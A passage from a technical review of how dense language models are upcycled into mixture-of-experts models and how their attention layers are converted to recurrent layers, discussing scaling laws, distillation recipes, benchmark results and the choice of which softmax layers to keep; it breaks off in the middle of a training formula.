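Liew, Kato and Takase (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, set out to explain the conflicting results with one formula. They trained dense models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters, upcycled them by plain copying and recorded the loss at many combinations of training lengths. Write D1 for the tokens the dense model trained on and D2 for the tokens the MoE trained on afterwards. The loss on held-out text then follows

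L = A · D1^(−α1) · D2^(−α2 + α3 log D1) + E

where A and the three exponents α1, α2 and α3 are positive constants that the researchers fit to their measurements. E is the loss that remains with unlimited data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The factor D1^(−α1) is the head start: the longer the dense model trained, the lower the loss from which the MoE continues. The exponent on D2 sets how fast the loss falls with further training.

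The interaction term, α3 log D1, reduces that exponent as D1 grows, so the longer the dense model trained, the more slowly the upcycled model improves. Liew and colleagues suggest that copies of a well-trained layer are already close to the best dense weights, which makes it harder for them to become different experts. They don't derive the term from theory, but it improves the fit. They trained a 0.1-billion-parameter model at five values of D1 and five of D2, then predicted each measurement from the others. For eight experts with two active, the error was 0.0031 with the interaction term and 0.0095 without it.

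A joint version of the law adds a term for N1, the number of parameters in the dense model, and fixes the design at eight experts with two active. With the published constants, the loss of the upcycled MoE is

L = 16.3 · D1^(−0.043) · D2^(−0.085 + 0.0008 log D1) + 8.53 · N1^(−0.112) + 0.165

and the loss of an MoE trained from scratch on D tokens is

L = 32.0 · D^(−0.161) + 7.05 · N1^(−0.080) + 0.165

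In this fit, doubling D2 cuts the first term of the upcycled model's loss by 4.6% if the dense model trained on 4 billion tokens, and by 4.2% if it trained on 2 trillion. For the model trained from scratch, the cut is 10.6%. Upcycled models therefore improve slowly however many tokens the dense model trained on, and the interaction slows them only slightly more.

More dense training slows later improvement but also increases the head start, and with these constants the head start outweighs the slowdown unless D2 exceeds about 10^23 tokens. Under this law, a developer choosing between checkpoints of the same dense model should therefore take the one that trained longest.

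### The threshold D*

Liew and colleagues define a threshold, D*, at which the two methods are equal. It is the number of tokens for which an MoE trained from scratch on D* tokens matches an upcycled one whose dense model trained on D* tokens and which then trained on D* more. Solving for it gives approximately

D* = 4 · (N1/10^9)^(−0.7 + 0.04 log(N1/10^9)) billion tokens.

For a dense model with 1 billion parameters, D* is 4 billion tokens. For 7 billion parameters, the natural logarithm of 7 is 1.95, so the exponent is −0.7 + 0.078 = −0.622, and D* is 4 · 7^(−0.622), or about 1.2 billion tokens. Liew and colleagues don't state the base of the logarithm, but the natural logarithm reproduces their other published results. With base 10, D* would be 1.1 billion tokens.

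These are tiny amounts of text compared with the 2 trillion tokens Llama 2 7B was trained on. D* is defined with D1 equal to D2, so it is not the general ceiling on further training that the paper's summary suggests. If it were, hardly any real upcycling project would make sense. Someone who downloads a finished model has a D1 hundreds of times larger than the D2 they have the compute to train on.

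Suppose a 1-billion-parameter dense model has trained on 2 trillion tokens, and its upcycled version trains on 10 billion more, which is already two and a half times D*. The formulas give a loss of 2.15 for the upcycled model and 2.29 for an MoE trained from scratch on the same 10 billion. The MoE trained from scratch would need about 36 billion tokens to reach 2.15. Upcycling is clearly better here, but the 26 billion tokens of MoE training it saves are only a little over 1% of the 2 trillion used to train the dense model.

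### With and without an existing checkpoint

Liew and colleagues also asked how a developer with no checkpoint should divide a fixed amount of computation between dense training and upcycled training. Under their law, even the best division gave a higher loss than training a dense model or an MoE directly, because the tokens that train the dense model could have trained the MoE instead. This agrees with Wei and colleagues' rule.

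A developer may still have reasons to train the dense model first. Komatsuzaki and colleagues mention a developer who doesn't know whether a dense model or an MoE will work better. That developer can train the dense model and upcycle it once its progress levels off. A company may also want to release both models. In either case the dense model has value of its own, which the calculation doesn't include.

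A developer who already has several dense models can use the law to decide how much further training each one needs. Training the MoE takes about 6 · N2 · D2 operations, where N2 is the number of active parameters and D2 is the number of further training tokens. Minimising the loss for a fixed number of operations gives a D2 that grows as N1, the dense model's size, to the power β/(α2 − α3 log D1). Here D1 is the number of tokens the dense model was trained on, and β is the exponent of the size term, 0.112. For the Llama 2 models, with D1 at 2 trillion, the power is 1.8, so going from the 7-billion-parameter model to the 70-billion one would call for about 63 times as many tokens. Upcycling a large model well therefore takes a lot of data, which makes it less attractive as a way to upgrade with little compute at that scale.

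### How far the law extends

The largest dense model used to fit the law had 1 billion parameters, and the training corpus held 368 billion tokens. Liew and colleagues say their runs reached a few hundred billion tokens, but the settings they list for the 1-billion model end at 74 billion. OLMo-1B had trained on 27 times that many. All the runs used to fit the law copied weights unchanged into full-size experts, so it can't be used to predict the results of Drop-Upcycling, which aims to remove the obstacle that Liew and colleagues blame for the interaction. In preliminary tests, Liew and colleagues saw no advantage from adding noise to the copied weights or changing some of them.

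The value of D* is much less certain than the formula suggests. For a 1-billion-parameter model with D1 and D2 equal, the formulas for the upcycled model and the model trained from scratch give losses within 0.02 of each other from 4 billion to 2 trillion tokens. The fit's validation error is 0.015, and rounding in the published constants could change the gap by a similar amount. Errors of this size could move D*, the point where the two curves cross, almost anywhere in that range, or mean that they never cross.

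The *OLMoE* experiment provides a test of the formulas because it used the same arrangement of eight experts with two active. For 2 trillion dense tokens and 500 billion further ones, the formulas predict that the upcycled model's loss will be about 0.03 lower than that of the model trained from scratch, but the real models were level. This error in loss is small, but loss falls so slowly at this stage that it corresponds to a large error in tokens.

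The strength of the interaction is uncertain too. When Liew and colleagues fit the 0.1-billion model alone, they got an interaction constant of 0.008, ten times the value from the joint fit. If the logarithm is natural there as well, that model would stop improving after upcycling once its dense version had trained on roughly 70 billion tokens, a limit that the joint fit does not imply.

An older experiment by Komatsuzaki and colleagues also doesn't fit well with the interaction. They upcycled a vision transformer from checkpoints at several stages of dense training, and the gain over continued dense training was about the same each time. The experiment used images and a different baseline, so it doesn't refute the law, but it is a reason not to assume that the slowdown is universal.

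It seems safe to conclude from the law that an upcycled model's head start shrinks with further training, and that dense training is a poor use of compute if its only purpose is to prepare an MoE. But the law's specific threshold shouldn't guide a decision about a model that has trained on trillions of tokens.

### Tests from 2026

*DivMoE* (Lou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest recent evidence for upcycling. The researchers built MoEs from Alibaba's dense Qwen3-1.7B and trained them for 500 billion tokens, the same length at which the upcycled and from-scratch models in *OLMoE* performed equally. The MoE trained from scratch averaged 20.7 across eleven benchmarks, while the plainly upcycled one averaged 45.1. With Llama 3.2 1B as the starting point, the scores were 18.5 and 32.8.

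One likely reason is how much training the dense model had already had. According to Jiang and colleagues, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 were trained on up to 36 trillion tokens. If the 1.7-billion-parameter model used that much, 500 billion tokens is about 1.4% of its training, far below the budgets at which anyone has seen a crossover.

The MoE trained from scratch also looks like a weak baseline. It scored 30.5 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions where guessing should score about 50. Either the scoring rejected badly formatted answers or the model trained poorly, perhaps because Lou and colleagues gave every model the same optimiser and number of steps. Another reason for caution is that Drop-Upcycling with small experts scored 21.8 in Lou and colleagues' tests, barely above training from scratch, although a version with rescaled weights worked well for Jiang and colleagues.

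The comparisons are easier to reconcile when the MoE's further training is expressed as a share of the dense model's cost:

| Comparison | Dense model | Further MoE training, relative to dense cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lou and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B | perhaps 1.4% | upcycled far ahead |
| *OLMoE* | 1B, 2 trillion tokens | 44% | level |
| Komatsuzaki and colleagues | T5-Base | 120% | level |
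| Wei and colleagues | 0.3B, 100 billion tokens | 200% | about level |
| Wei and colleagues | 0.3B, 300 billion tokens | 200% | from scratch ahead |

The percentages are only roughly comparable because they mix arithmetic operations, training time and GPU hours, and the models also differ in many other ways. But none of these studies reports a clear win for upcycling once the MoE's training has used more than about 120% as much compute as the dense model's, or a clear loss below about 40%.

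The Allen Institute for AI has continued to train its mixtures of experts from scratch. In *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026) explain that their planned runs are far longer than the 500 billion tokens over which the upcycled *OLMoE* model stayed ahead of the one trained from scratch. They accept that upcycling can be attractive when a compatible checkpoint exists and the continuation is short. They report no new comparison and rely mainly on the institute's own *OLMoE* experiment, so their decision adds little independent support for training from scratch.

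*EMO* (2026) proposes a method between upcycling and training from scratch. Training starts with a few experts and adds more in stages, with a calculated token budget for each stage. *EMO* argues that copying one layer into many experts in a single step is too abrupt and not efficient enough.

Whether a continuation counts as short depends on how long the dense checkpoint was trained. Jiang and colleagues trained their upcycled Marco-MoE models on 5.1 trillion tokens, about the length that led the *OLMoE* team to reject upcycling. That is 250% of OLMo-1B's training, but only about 14% of the training of a dense model that saw 36 trillion tokens. The 100-billion-token trial by Jiang and colleagues was too short to show whether the head start lasted for the other 5 trillion.

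## Replacing attention with a recurrent state

Upcycling leaves the KV cache in place. To remove it, developers replace the softmax attention layers with recurrent layers that have a fixed-size state, a conversion often called linearisation. This does more damage than upcycling because no fixed-size state can reproduce softmax attention exactly. In *Taylor-Calibrate*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) replaced some of the attention layers in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B and copied the old query, key, value and output matrices into the new layers. The resulting model had a perplexity of about 37,000, which is roughly the uncertainty of picking at random from 37,000 tokens. Further training can repair most of this damage on short texts, and conversion methods differ mainly in how they direct that training.

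### From attention layer to recurrent layer

Most recent recipes follow the same steps. Goldstein, Alcaide and colleagues (2025), in *RADLADS*, describe them in detail for their conversions of Qwen2.5 models into recurrent networks of the RWKV family:

1. They copy the embeddings, normalisation layers, feed-forward layers and output head. The new layers inherit W_Q, W_K, W_V and the output matrix W_O, and parts that a transformer lacks, such as gates, start from standard values.
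2. They run each new layer alongside the attention layer it will replace, give both the same input, and train the new layer to produce the same output. This takes about 100 million tokens.
3. They remove the old attention layers and train the whole model on 250 to 700 million tokens to match the original's next-token probabilities, with the usual KL loss.
4. They train on another 100 million tokens with the ordinary next-token loss, using texts of 16,384 tokens instead of 512. Distilling on texts of 4,096 tokens in the previous step can largely replace this one.

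The alignment in the second step minimises the squared distance between the outputs of the old and new layers:

L_match = (1 / (N · n)) Σ_ℓ Σ_t ‖ a_(ℓ,t) − b_(ℓ,t) ‖²

Here ℓ runs over the N replaced layers and t over the n positions in the text, a_(ℓ,t) is the output of the old attention layer, and b_(ℓ,t) is the output of the new one. Each new layer receives the input that the original model would have given it, so an error in one layer doesn't affect the next, and all the layers can train at once. Once the old layers are gone, small errors add up from layer to layer, and the distillation step has to correct them. When Goldstein and colleagues skipped alignment, the distillation loss levelled off at a higher value, and longer training didn't bring it down.

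Some of the copied weights matter more than others. In *Cross-Architecture Transfer Learning for Linear-Cost Inference Transformers*, Choi (2024) copied weights from Pythia-410M, a transformer trained on 200 billion tokens, into a 430-million-parameter RetNet, a recurrent design, and trained it on 150 billion tokens without a teacher. The new model averaged 45.3 on six tests when it started from random weights, 44.9 with only the embeddings and output head copied, and 47.2 with the feed-forward layers copied as well. Also copying the attention output matrix lowered the average to 47.0, although this matrix helped when the new model was also a transformer. These differences are small, but they fit the common view that the feed-forward layers hold most of a model's factual knowledge. Goldstein and colleagues found that their conversions still worked surprisingly well when the query, key, value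 and output matrices started random, though consistently worse than with copied ones.

Choi's converted RetNet needed 60 billion tokens to pass the score that the RetNet trained from scratch reached at 150 billion, which he describes as a 2.5-fold saving. That figure excludes the 200 billion tokens already used to train Pythia.

Most of the evidence is against freezing the feed-forward layers and training only the new layers, even if the feed-forward layers hold the knowledge. Choi's RetNet scored 44.6 with the copied weights frozen throughout training, below the model trained from random weights. Freezing also hurt the conversions by Goldstein and colleagues, who suggest that the feed-forward layers have to adapt to the way the new layers pass on information. However, when Bick, Li and colleagues (2024) converted a smaller model in *Transformers to SSMs*, freezing everything except the new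 layers lowered the score by only 1.3 points.

Goldstein and colleagues instead protect the copied weights with a low learning rate. The new layers start at a rate 100 times higher, and once the whole model is training, the rate stays close to the original model's final pre-training rate. In upcycling, He and colleagues found that such a low rate kept the copied experts from diverging. But when attention is replaced, the copied layers are meant to stay roughly as they were, so a low rate helps.

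### What the new layers learn to match

Conversions from before 2025 are now mostly of historical interest, but they show what happens when a recipe leaves out one of these steps. The T2R method of 2021 replaced softmax attention with linear attention, then continued training on about 3.5 billion tokens. SUPRA did much the same at a larger scale in 2024, turning Mistral 7B into a recurrent model with 100 billion tokens of training. In a comparison of several such methods by Goldstein and colleagues, SUPRA's model scored 77.1 on HellaSwag, which tests picking the most plausible continuation of a short passage, against Mistral's 81.0. On MMLU its score fell from 62.4 to 33.1, where guessing among the four answers would give 25.

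Manifest AI's Brumby-14B (2025) also relied on continued next-token training. The company replaced the attention in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with a recurrent layer of its own design. The low cost the company reported covers only the retraining, not the much larger cost of training the Qwen model.

#### Attention maps

Bick and colleagues' method, MOHAWK, matches the original model at three levels, starting with the attention weights. These weights form a table, or map, with an entry a_(t,i) for each token t and each earlier token i. A recurrent layer has no such table, but one can be calculated from its equations. In linear attention the entry is q_t · k_i. In Mamba-2, an SSM, it is a similar product multiplied by all the decay factors between the two positions. MOHAWK first trains each new layer to minimise

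√( Σ_(t,i) (a_(t,i) − b_(t,i))² )

where b_(t,i) is the entry for the new layer. It then matches the outputs of each layer and finally distils the whole model.

Bick and colleagues set up the new layers so that they initially differed from the old ones only in this map. They set Mamba-2's output gate to 1, made its short convolution pass its input through unchanged, and removed a normalisation layer that had no equivalent in the transformer.

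They also tested each stage on Microsoft's Phi-1.5, a transformer with 1.3 billion parameters, giving every version 5 billion tokens in total. The scores are averages over six tests of common sense and language:

| Training stages | Phi with new Mamba-2 layers | Phi with new softmax attention layers |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation only | 54.5 | 59.9 |
| Output alignment only | 53.3 | 63.1 |
| Output alignment, then distillation | 62.3 | 64.3 |
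| Map matching, output alignment, then distillation | 62.7 | 64.9 |

The last column is a control that keeps the Phi architecture but starts its attention layers from random weights. The full recipe brought this model back to the original's average of 64.9. Since the recipe can restore attention layers, the Mamba-2 model's remaining gap of about two points probably comes from the change in architecture.

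Matching the attention maps added only 0.4 points to the converted model's score, and it takes a lot of memory because each head in each layer has a map with about 2 million entries for a text of 2,048 tokens. In *Attention Bridge*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) consider this impractical for long training runs. They instead train the two SSM projections that correspond to keys and queries to match the teacher's keys and queries directly, although their students start from random weights. Goldstein and colleagues found that matching attention scores before aligning the outputs neither shortened training nor lowered the final loss.

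#### Attention outputs

LoLCATs (2024) relied on matching the outputs of the attention layers. It keeps linear attention but passes keys and queries through a learned function φ, called a feature map, so that the state and output become

S_t = S_(t−1) + v_t φ(k_t)^T and o_t = S_t φ(q_t)

If φ(k) · φ(q) is close to the exponential in softmax attention, the new layer behaves much like the old one. LoLCATs trains φ until the two layers' outputs agree, then adjusts the rest of the model with low-rank updates. Each update adds the product of two thin matrices to a large matrix, which requires training fewer weights than changing the large matrix directly. The whole conversion took only about 40 million tokens.

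The purely recurrent version of Llama 3 8B scored 23.8 on MMLU, slightly below random guessing. Goldstein and colleagues attribute this to the low-rank updates and the simple form of linear attention. In their own experiments, low-rank updates hurt performance nearly everywhere except in the embeddings. The LoLCATs team got much better scores by adding softmax attention over a window of recent tokens, but that model was no longer purely recurrent.

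RADLADS also matches outputs, which Goldstein and colleagues call attention hidden states, but it trains all the weights and uses a more capable recurrent layer. Later work has mostly kept this approach, which doesn't need a map, so the same loss works for any new layer.

### How Gated DeltaNet updates its state

In plain linear attention, the state only ever grows, and a new value for an old key is added to the previous one. Gated DeltaNet, a linear attention layer that Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models use alongside softmax attention, can replace a stored value. Raje, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Attention Linearization*, write its update as

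S_t = α_t S_(t−1) (I − β_t k_t k_t^T) + β_t v_t k_t^T

where I is the identity matrix, and α_t and β_t are numbers between 0 and 1 that the layer computes from the current token. The layer then reads the state with o_t = S_t q_t, as in linear attention.

The roles of the two gates become clear if one reads the new state with the key that has just been written. For a key of length one, k_t^T k_t = 1, so

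S_t k_t = (1 − β_t) · α_t S_(t−1) k_t + β_t v_t

Gated DeltaNet mixes the old value stored under a key with the new value. The write gate β_t sets the proportions. At β_t = 1 the new value replaces the old one, and at β_t = 0 nothing is written. Suppose the state returns 10 for some key and the next value for that key is 4. Plain linear attention would then return 14, while Gated DeltaNet with α = 1 and β_t = 0.75 would return 0.25 · 10 + 0.75 · 4 = 5.5.

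For a key k' orthogonal to k_t, the same calculation gives S_t k' = α_t S_(t−1) k'. The write gate β_t has no effect on that entry, but the decay gate α_t shrinks it, along with everything else in the state. The layer can therefore forget all of its old contents gradually with α_t or overwrite one item with β_t. Without α_t, the layer is called DeltaNet.

The version that Zhou and colleagues use also has an output gate, which scales each channel of the result depending on the current token before W_O is applied:

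y_t = W_O ( norm(o_t) ⊙ g(x_t) )

with ⊙ for multiplication entry by entry. None of these gates prevents interference between items whose keys overlap.

### Starting values for the gates

A transformer has no gates to copy, so a converted layer's gates would normally start out unrelated to the old layer's behavior. Zhou and colleagues set them from measurements of the teacher's attention. They relate softmax attention to a linear recurrence using the Taylor expansion of the exponential, which gives their method its name.

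The decay gate comes from how far back each attention head looks. If a head looks back d tokens on average, the state should lose half of its contents after d tokens, so

α^d = 1/2, and therefore α = exp(−ln 2 / d)

For d = 100 this gives α ≈ 0.993, and for d = 10 it gives 0.933. The write gate depends on how concentrated the head's attention is, with a target of 0.3 for the most diffuse head in a layer and 0.7 for the most concentrated. Zhou and colleagues also rescale the value matrix to match the size of the old layer's output, and start with the output gate close to zero so that a badly adjusted layer does little harm. Bick and colleagues had instead opened the output gate fully, to make the new layer match the old one as closely as possible. Both methods then run a short round of layer-by-layer alignment.

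In the test on Qwen2.5-3B, setting the output gates to zero reduced perplexity from about 37,300 to 22,500. Using the full set of calculated values did no better without alignment. Alignment alone reduced perplexity to 2,016, and alignment combined with the calculated values reduced it to 424. The calculated values therefore seem to help mainly by giving alignment a better start. The model was still nearly useless at this point, averaging 32.1 on the short tests, compared with 67.3 for the original.

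The advantage of the new starting values shrinks during distillation. After 100 million training tokens, a converted Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 62.6 with them and 37.2 without them, against 64.8 for the original model. After 700 million tokens, the scores were 64.4 and 61.4. For Qwen2.5-3B with the same choice of layers, the difference after 100 million tokens was 0.3 points. In several runs that Zhou and colleagues selected as representative, the new starting values reduced the distillation tokens needed to reach a given quality by a factor of 4.9 to 9.2.

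All of these models kept softmax attention in 25 to 75% of their layers. The untrained models improved least when they kept the fewest attention layers, so the savings may be smaller when a conversion replaces every layer.

### Which recurrent layer works best

Haller, Golde and Akbik (2025), in *What Matters in Linearizing Language Models?*, compared seven recurrent layers under the same conditions. They replaced every attention layer in three SmolLM2 transformers with 135 million, 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters. Each conversion used 3 billion tokens of web text in 512-token pieces, first to align the new layers' outputs, then to align the hidden representations, and finally to distil the whole model. The table gives each converted model's average score on seven short tests as a share of the original's.

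| New layer | What it does to the old state at each token | 140M | 360M | 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | leaves it unchanged | 73.2% | 70.1% | 70.9% |
| RetNet | shrinks it by a fixed factor | 86.1% | 82.2% | 87.1% |
| GLA | shrinks each channel by a learned factor | 87.6% | 85.8% | 86.5% |
| xLSTM | shrinks it by a learned factor per head | 92.6% | 89.8% | 91.6% |
| DeltaNet | overwrites the value under the new key | 85.1% | 78.0% | 88.6% |
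| Gated DeltaNet | overwrites, and shrinks by a learned factor per head | 88.5% | 87.2% | 94.2% |
| Kimi Delta Attention | overwrites, and shrinks each channel by a learned factor | 90.2% | 82.7% | 82.0% |

The ranking is only partly stable across sizes, although Haller and colleagues describe it as stable. Linear attention comes last by a wide margin at every size, and xLSTM and Gated DeltaNet are always among the best three. But Kimi Delta Attention falls from second place to sixth, and DeltaNet rises from sixth to third. Gated DeltaNet leads at 1.7 billion parameters, but a lead at one size is weak evidence for the suggestion that overwriting scales better than decay alone.

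The percentages also overstate how much of the original's performance is kept, because a model that guesses still gets part of the original's score. WinoGrande, one of the seven tests, offers two answers to each question, so guessing scores 50%, which is 76% of the largest SmolLM2 model's score of 65.8%. Goldstein and colleagues subtract the guessing score from both models' scores before dividing, so their percentages can't be compared with these.

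Haller and colleagues continued training the converted 1.7-billion-parameter models to 10 billion tokens, but the gaps between the replacement layers remained. The best ones improved little after 6 or 7 billion tokens, and some weaker ones levelled off earlier and lower.

Two other teams also found linear attention to be a poor replacement, though they disagree about how poor. Bick and colleagues fitted different kinds of recurrent layer to attention maps from Llama 2 7B. With a state size of 16, the error was about 0.62 for linear attention and 0.48 for Mamba-2. With a state size of 64, the errors were 0.13 and 0.10. They fitted each map separately, so these errors show the best a layer could do rather than what it learns. A Phi-1.5 model converted to linear attention averaged 36.4 on five tests, barely above the 35 expected from guessing, while one converted to Mamba-2 averaged 59.2.

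Goldstein and colleagues got much better results from linear attention with their recipe. Their converted Qwen2.5-7B scored 54.9 on MMLU with linear attention, 65.7 with a layer based on RWKV-6 and 68.2 with one based on RWKV-7, compared with 71.7 for the original model. RWKV-7 also matched the original attention outputs more closely during alignment. A recipe can therefore partly compensate for a weak layer, but a better layer still adds more than ten points.

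A layer that works well in a model trained from scratch may need changes before it works well in a conversion. Goldstein and colleagues found that the short convolution in RWKV helped with RWKV-6 but barely helped with RWKV-7. The normalisation that many recurrent layers apply to their output made training unstable at about 14 billion parameters and above, so they replaced the normalisation with a rescaling of the keys. They expect each new design to need similarly careful testing.

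Haller and colleagues also tested whether post-training could close the gap. They tuned the converted 1.7-billion-parameter models on 1.1 million example instructions and answers. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, the transformer scored 56.7 after the same tuning, while the best converted model, which used xLSTM layers, scored 45.1. When they instead converted a model that was already instruction-tuned, the best converted version, which used Gated DeltaNet, scored 47.1 and its teacher scored 60.2. In the first experiment, the four instruction and reasoning scores listed for Gated DeltaNet are identical to those for GLA. This looks like a copying error, so the exact ranking there is doubtful.

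### How close the converted models come

The largest full conversions that Goldstein and colleagues list had about 8 billion parameters in 2024 and 72 billion in 2025. Bick and colleagues used 3 billion tokens for Phi-Mamba, which has 1.5 billion parameters. They used 80 million of those tokens for map matching and 160 million for output alignment. Llamba, a 2025 successor, converted Llama models of up to 8 billion parameters with 8 to 12 billion tokens. Goldstein and colleagues used at most 700 million tokens for each of their QRWKV models. The table gives the scores they list for each original model and its conversion.

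| Converted model | Original | MMLU, original | MMLU, converted | HellaSwag, original | HellaSwag, converted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-Mamba 1.5B (2024) | Phi-1.5 | 41.8 | 24.2 | 62.6 | 60.2 |
| Llamba-8B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 68.0 | 61.0 | 79.3 | 77.6 |
| QRWKV7-7B | Qwen2.5-7B Instruct | 71.7 | 68.2 | 80.5 | 79.3 |
| QRWKV6-32B | Qwen2.5-32B Instruct | 81.8 | 76.6 | 85.2 | 83.0 |
| QRWKV6-72B | Qwen2.5-72B Instruct | 83.4 | 77.5 | 87.4 | 85.7 |

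All five models stay within 2.5 points of the original on HellaSwag, but they lose between 3.5 and 17.6 points on MMLU. Phi-Mamba shows that an average over easy tests can be misleading. It averaged 62.6 on the six tests in Bick and colleagues' main comparison, against 64.9 for Phi-1.5 and 59.6 for a Mamba-2 model of similar size trained from scratch on 315 billion tokens. The six tests did not include MMLU, on which Phi-Mamba did no better than guessing.

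The drop in MMLU scores may come from the recurrent state, which is weaker than attention at exact lookups. To answer a multiple-choice question, a model has to look back at which letter belongs to which answer. The copied feed-forward layers should preserve most of the knowledge that MMLU tests. None of these teams directly tested whether weaker lookup explains the drop.

Phi-Mamba also inherited weaknesses from its teacher, Phi-1.5. On LAMBADA, which tests prediction of the last word of a passage, Phi-Mamba scored 50.1 and Phi-1.5 scored 53.4, while the Mamba-2 model trained from scratch scored 65.7. Part of Phi-Mamba's advantage on the other tests therefore probably comes from the data Microsoft used to train Phi-1.5, not from the conversion method.

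Comparing Llamba with an 8-billion-parameter model is somewhat generous, because it was also distilled from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which scores 82.3 on MMLU. It is unclear how much a larger teacher helps. When Goldstein and colleagues distilled a 7-billion-parameter QRWKV model from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen, its LAMBADA score rose from 68.4 to 70.7, but its MMLU score fell from 68.2 to 66.7.

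Goldstein and colleagues put the cost of the largest conversion, of a 72-billion-parameter model, at less than $2,000. Their timings add up to 67.5 hours on eight AMD MI300X chips, or 540 chip-hours, so the estimate holds if a chip rents for no more than about $3.70 an hour. The estimate covers one successful run and excludes the experiments that produced the recipe and the original training of Qwen2.5-72B.

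Conversion still lowers quality, by more than a relative score of 90% suggests. QRWKV6-72B scores 77.5 on MMLU, less than one point above the converted 32-billion-parameter model and 4.3 points below the original 32-billion-parameter transformer. A developer who cares mainly about questions like MMLU's would do better with the smaller unconverted model, unless the texts are long enough for the memory savings to matter. But these conversions are weakest on long texts. In tests by Raje and colleagues, a converted 7-billion-parameter QRWKV model found almost none of the facts hidden in texts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, while its teacher found them all.

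## Recovering long-context recall and reasoning after conversion

Other converted models have shown a weakness similar to that of the QRWKV model that found almost no hidden facts. Raje and colleagues compared that model and other earlier conversions with their originals on three kinds of test. Six short tests, including HellaSwag and MMLU, cover common sense and knowledge. For retrieval, they hid numbers in 4,000 to 32,000 tokens of filler text and asked the models for one or more of them. The mathematics tests range from school word problems to the AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students. The table gives each converted model's average as a share of the original's.

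| Converted model | Softmax attention layers | Short tests | Retrieval | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QRWKV6-7B | none | 97.3% | 0.1% | 21.6% |
| Llamba-3B | none | 99.6% | 0.8% | 47.0% |
| Zebra-Llama-3B | some | 100.1% | 43.6% | 66.4% |
| Zebra-Llama-8B | some | 96.8% | 68.0% | 59.9% |
| HypeNet-5B | some | 94.4% | 58.0% | 10.9% |

On the short tests, Llamba-3B did almost as well as the original Llama 3.2 3B, but it found 0.7% of the hidden numbers, while the original found 94.1%. Hybrid attention models, which keep softmax attention in some layers, did much better, but even the best missed about a third of the numbers.

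### Why short tests miss the damage

On long contexts, the fixed-size state is much smaller than the cache it replaces. Each softmax layer in Alibaba's Qwen3-4B shares keys and values between heads and stores 2,048 numbers per token, so a recurrent state with 32 heads of 128 × 128 numbers is as large as the layer's cache for 256 tokens. At 32,768 tokens, the cache would be 128 times as large as the state. The recurrent layer therefore has to discard most of the context before it sees the question.

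The other problem comes from the student's own errors. Ordinary distillation trains the student on fixed text from a corpus, so the preceding text is always well-formed. During generation, a wrong token enters the state and influences every later prediction. A softmax layer can still attend to the exact wording of the prompt, but a recurrent layer has only the altered state. Raje and colleagues found that converted models often became repetitive or produced unrelated prose during long answers.

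Most short tests can't reveal either problem, because the model only reads a brief question and assigns a probability to each of several ready-made answers. It never has to continue from its own mistakes. Suppose each token a model writes has a 1 in 10,000 chance of introducing an error it can't recover from. If these errors were independent, which real ones aren't, a 200-token answer would avoid them 98% of the time and a 10,000-token answer only 37% of the time. Answers as long as the second are normal for reasoning models, and one AIME solution that Raje and colleagues print takes about 10,000 tokens.

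### Keeping softmax attention in some layers

The simplest repair is to convert only some of the layers. If a model has L layers and keeps softmax attention in L_F of them, its memory use for a text of n tokens is roughly

M(n) = a · L_F · n · d + b · (L − L_F) · d²

where d is the size of each head, and a and b depend on the number of heads. Only the first term grows with the text. For their own conversions, Raje and colleagues kept 9 of 36 layers. With the sizes above and two bytes per number, the original Qwen3-4B needs 19.3 gigabytes of cache for 131,072 tokens. The nine remaining softmax layers need 4.8 gigabytes, and the 27 recurrent states add only about 0.03.

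This agrees with the roughly fourfold saving that Raje and colleagues measured at that length. Their hybrids also produced about twice as many tokens per second when the server handled many requests at once. However, the saving can never exceed 36/9 = 4, and the cache still grows with every token, whereas a fully recurrent model's memory use stays constant.

Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models*, measured how recall depends on the number of original attention layers kept. They converted the 28-layer Qwen3-1.7B using two kinds of recurrent layer, gated linear attention (GLA) and Gated DeltaNet, and tested the resulting models on RULER, a set of 13 long-context tasks.

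| Softmax attention layers | RULER score, GLA | RULER score, Gated DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|
| 28 (original) | 87.7 | 87.7 |
| 14 | 76.9 | 80.7 |
| 7 | 67.3 | 74.5 |
| 4 | 60.1 | 64.5 |
| 0 | 9.6 | 21.9 |

Four softmax layers restore more than half of the lost score, and each further layer adds less. Even with half of the layers intact, the model still scores at least seven points below the original. These models had undergone ordinary distillation on fixed text, then next-token training on longer text.

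Keeping some softmax layers isn't enough if the other layers can't support them. As a comparison, Raje and colleagues kept the same nine softmax layers in Qwen3-4B but restricted attention in the other 27 to the last 256 tokens plus four fixed positions, without any distillation. Although nine layers could still attend to the whole text, the converted model failed every test of finding a single number hidden in 32,000 tokens. Its score on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, fell from 96.4 to 17.4. Presumably, a softmax layer finds the right token only if earlier layers have prepared matching keys and queries, and changing attention in those layers disrupts this.

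### Choosing which layers to keep

There are about 94 million ways to keep 9 of 36 layers, and properly testing each one would include retraining the model. The approach that takes the least compute is to keep every fourth layer, regardless of what the layers do. Several methods instead try to measure which layers matter.

KL-guided selection starts with a fully converted model, restores softmax attention in one layer at a time, distils each version and ranks the layers by how much the KL loss improves. HALO, the method behind the HypeNet models, instead starts with the original model, replaces one layer at a time and ranks the layers by how much performance changes. Both methods score each layer in isolation. If two layers do the same job, both look dispensable because either can make up for the loss of the other, but replacing both may ruin the model.

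Lan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models*, built FlashMorph to score all the layers together. They first train a recurrent replacement for every softmax layer by aligning the outputs. Each layer l then gets a gate g_l, a number between 0 and 1 that mixes the softmax output F_l with the recurrent output R_l:

h_l = g_l · F_l + (1 − g_l) · R_l

All the gates start at 1, which reproduces the original model. Training minimises

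L = L_align + 0.1 · Σ_l g_l

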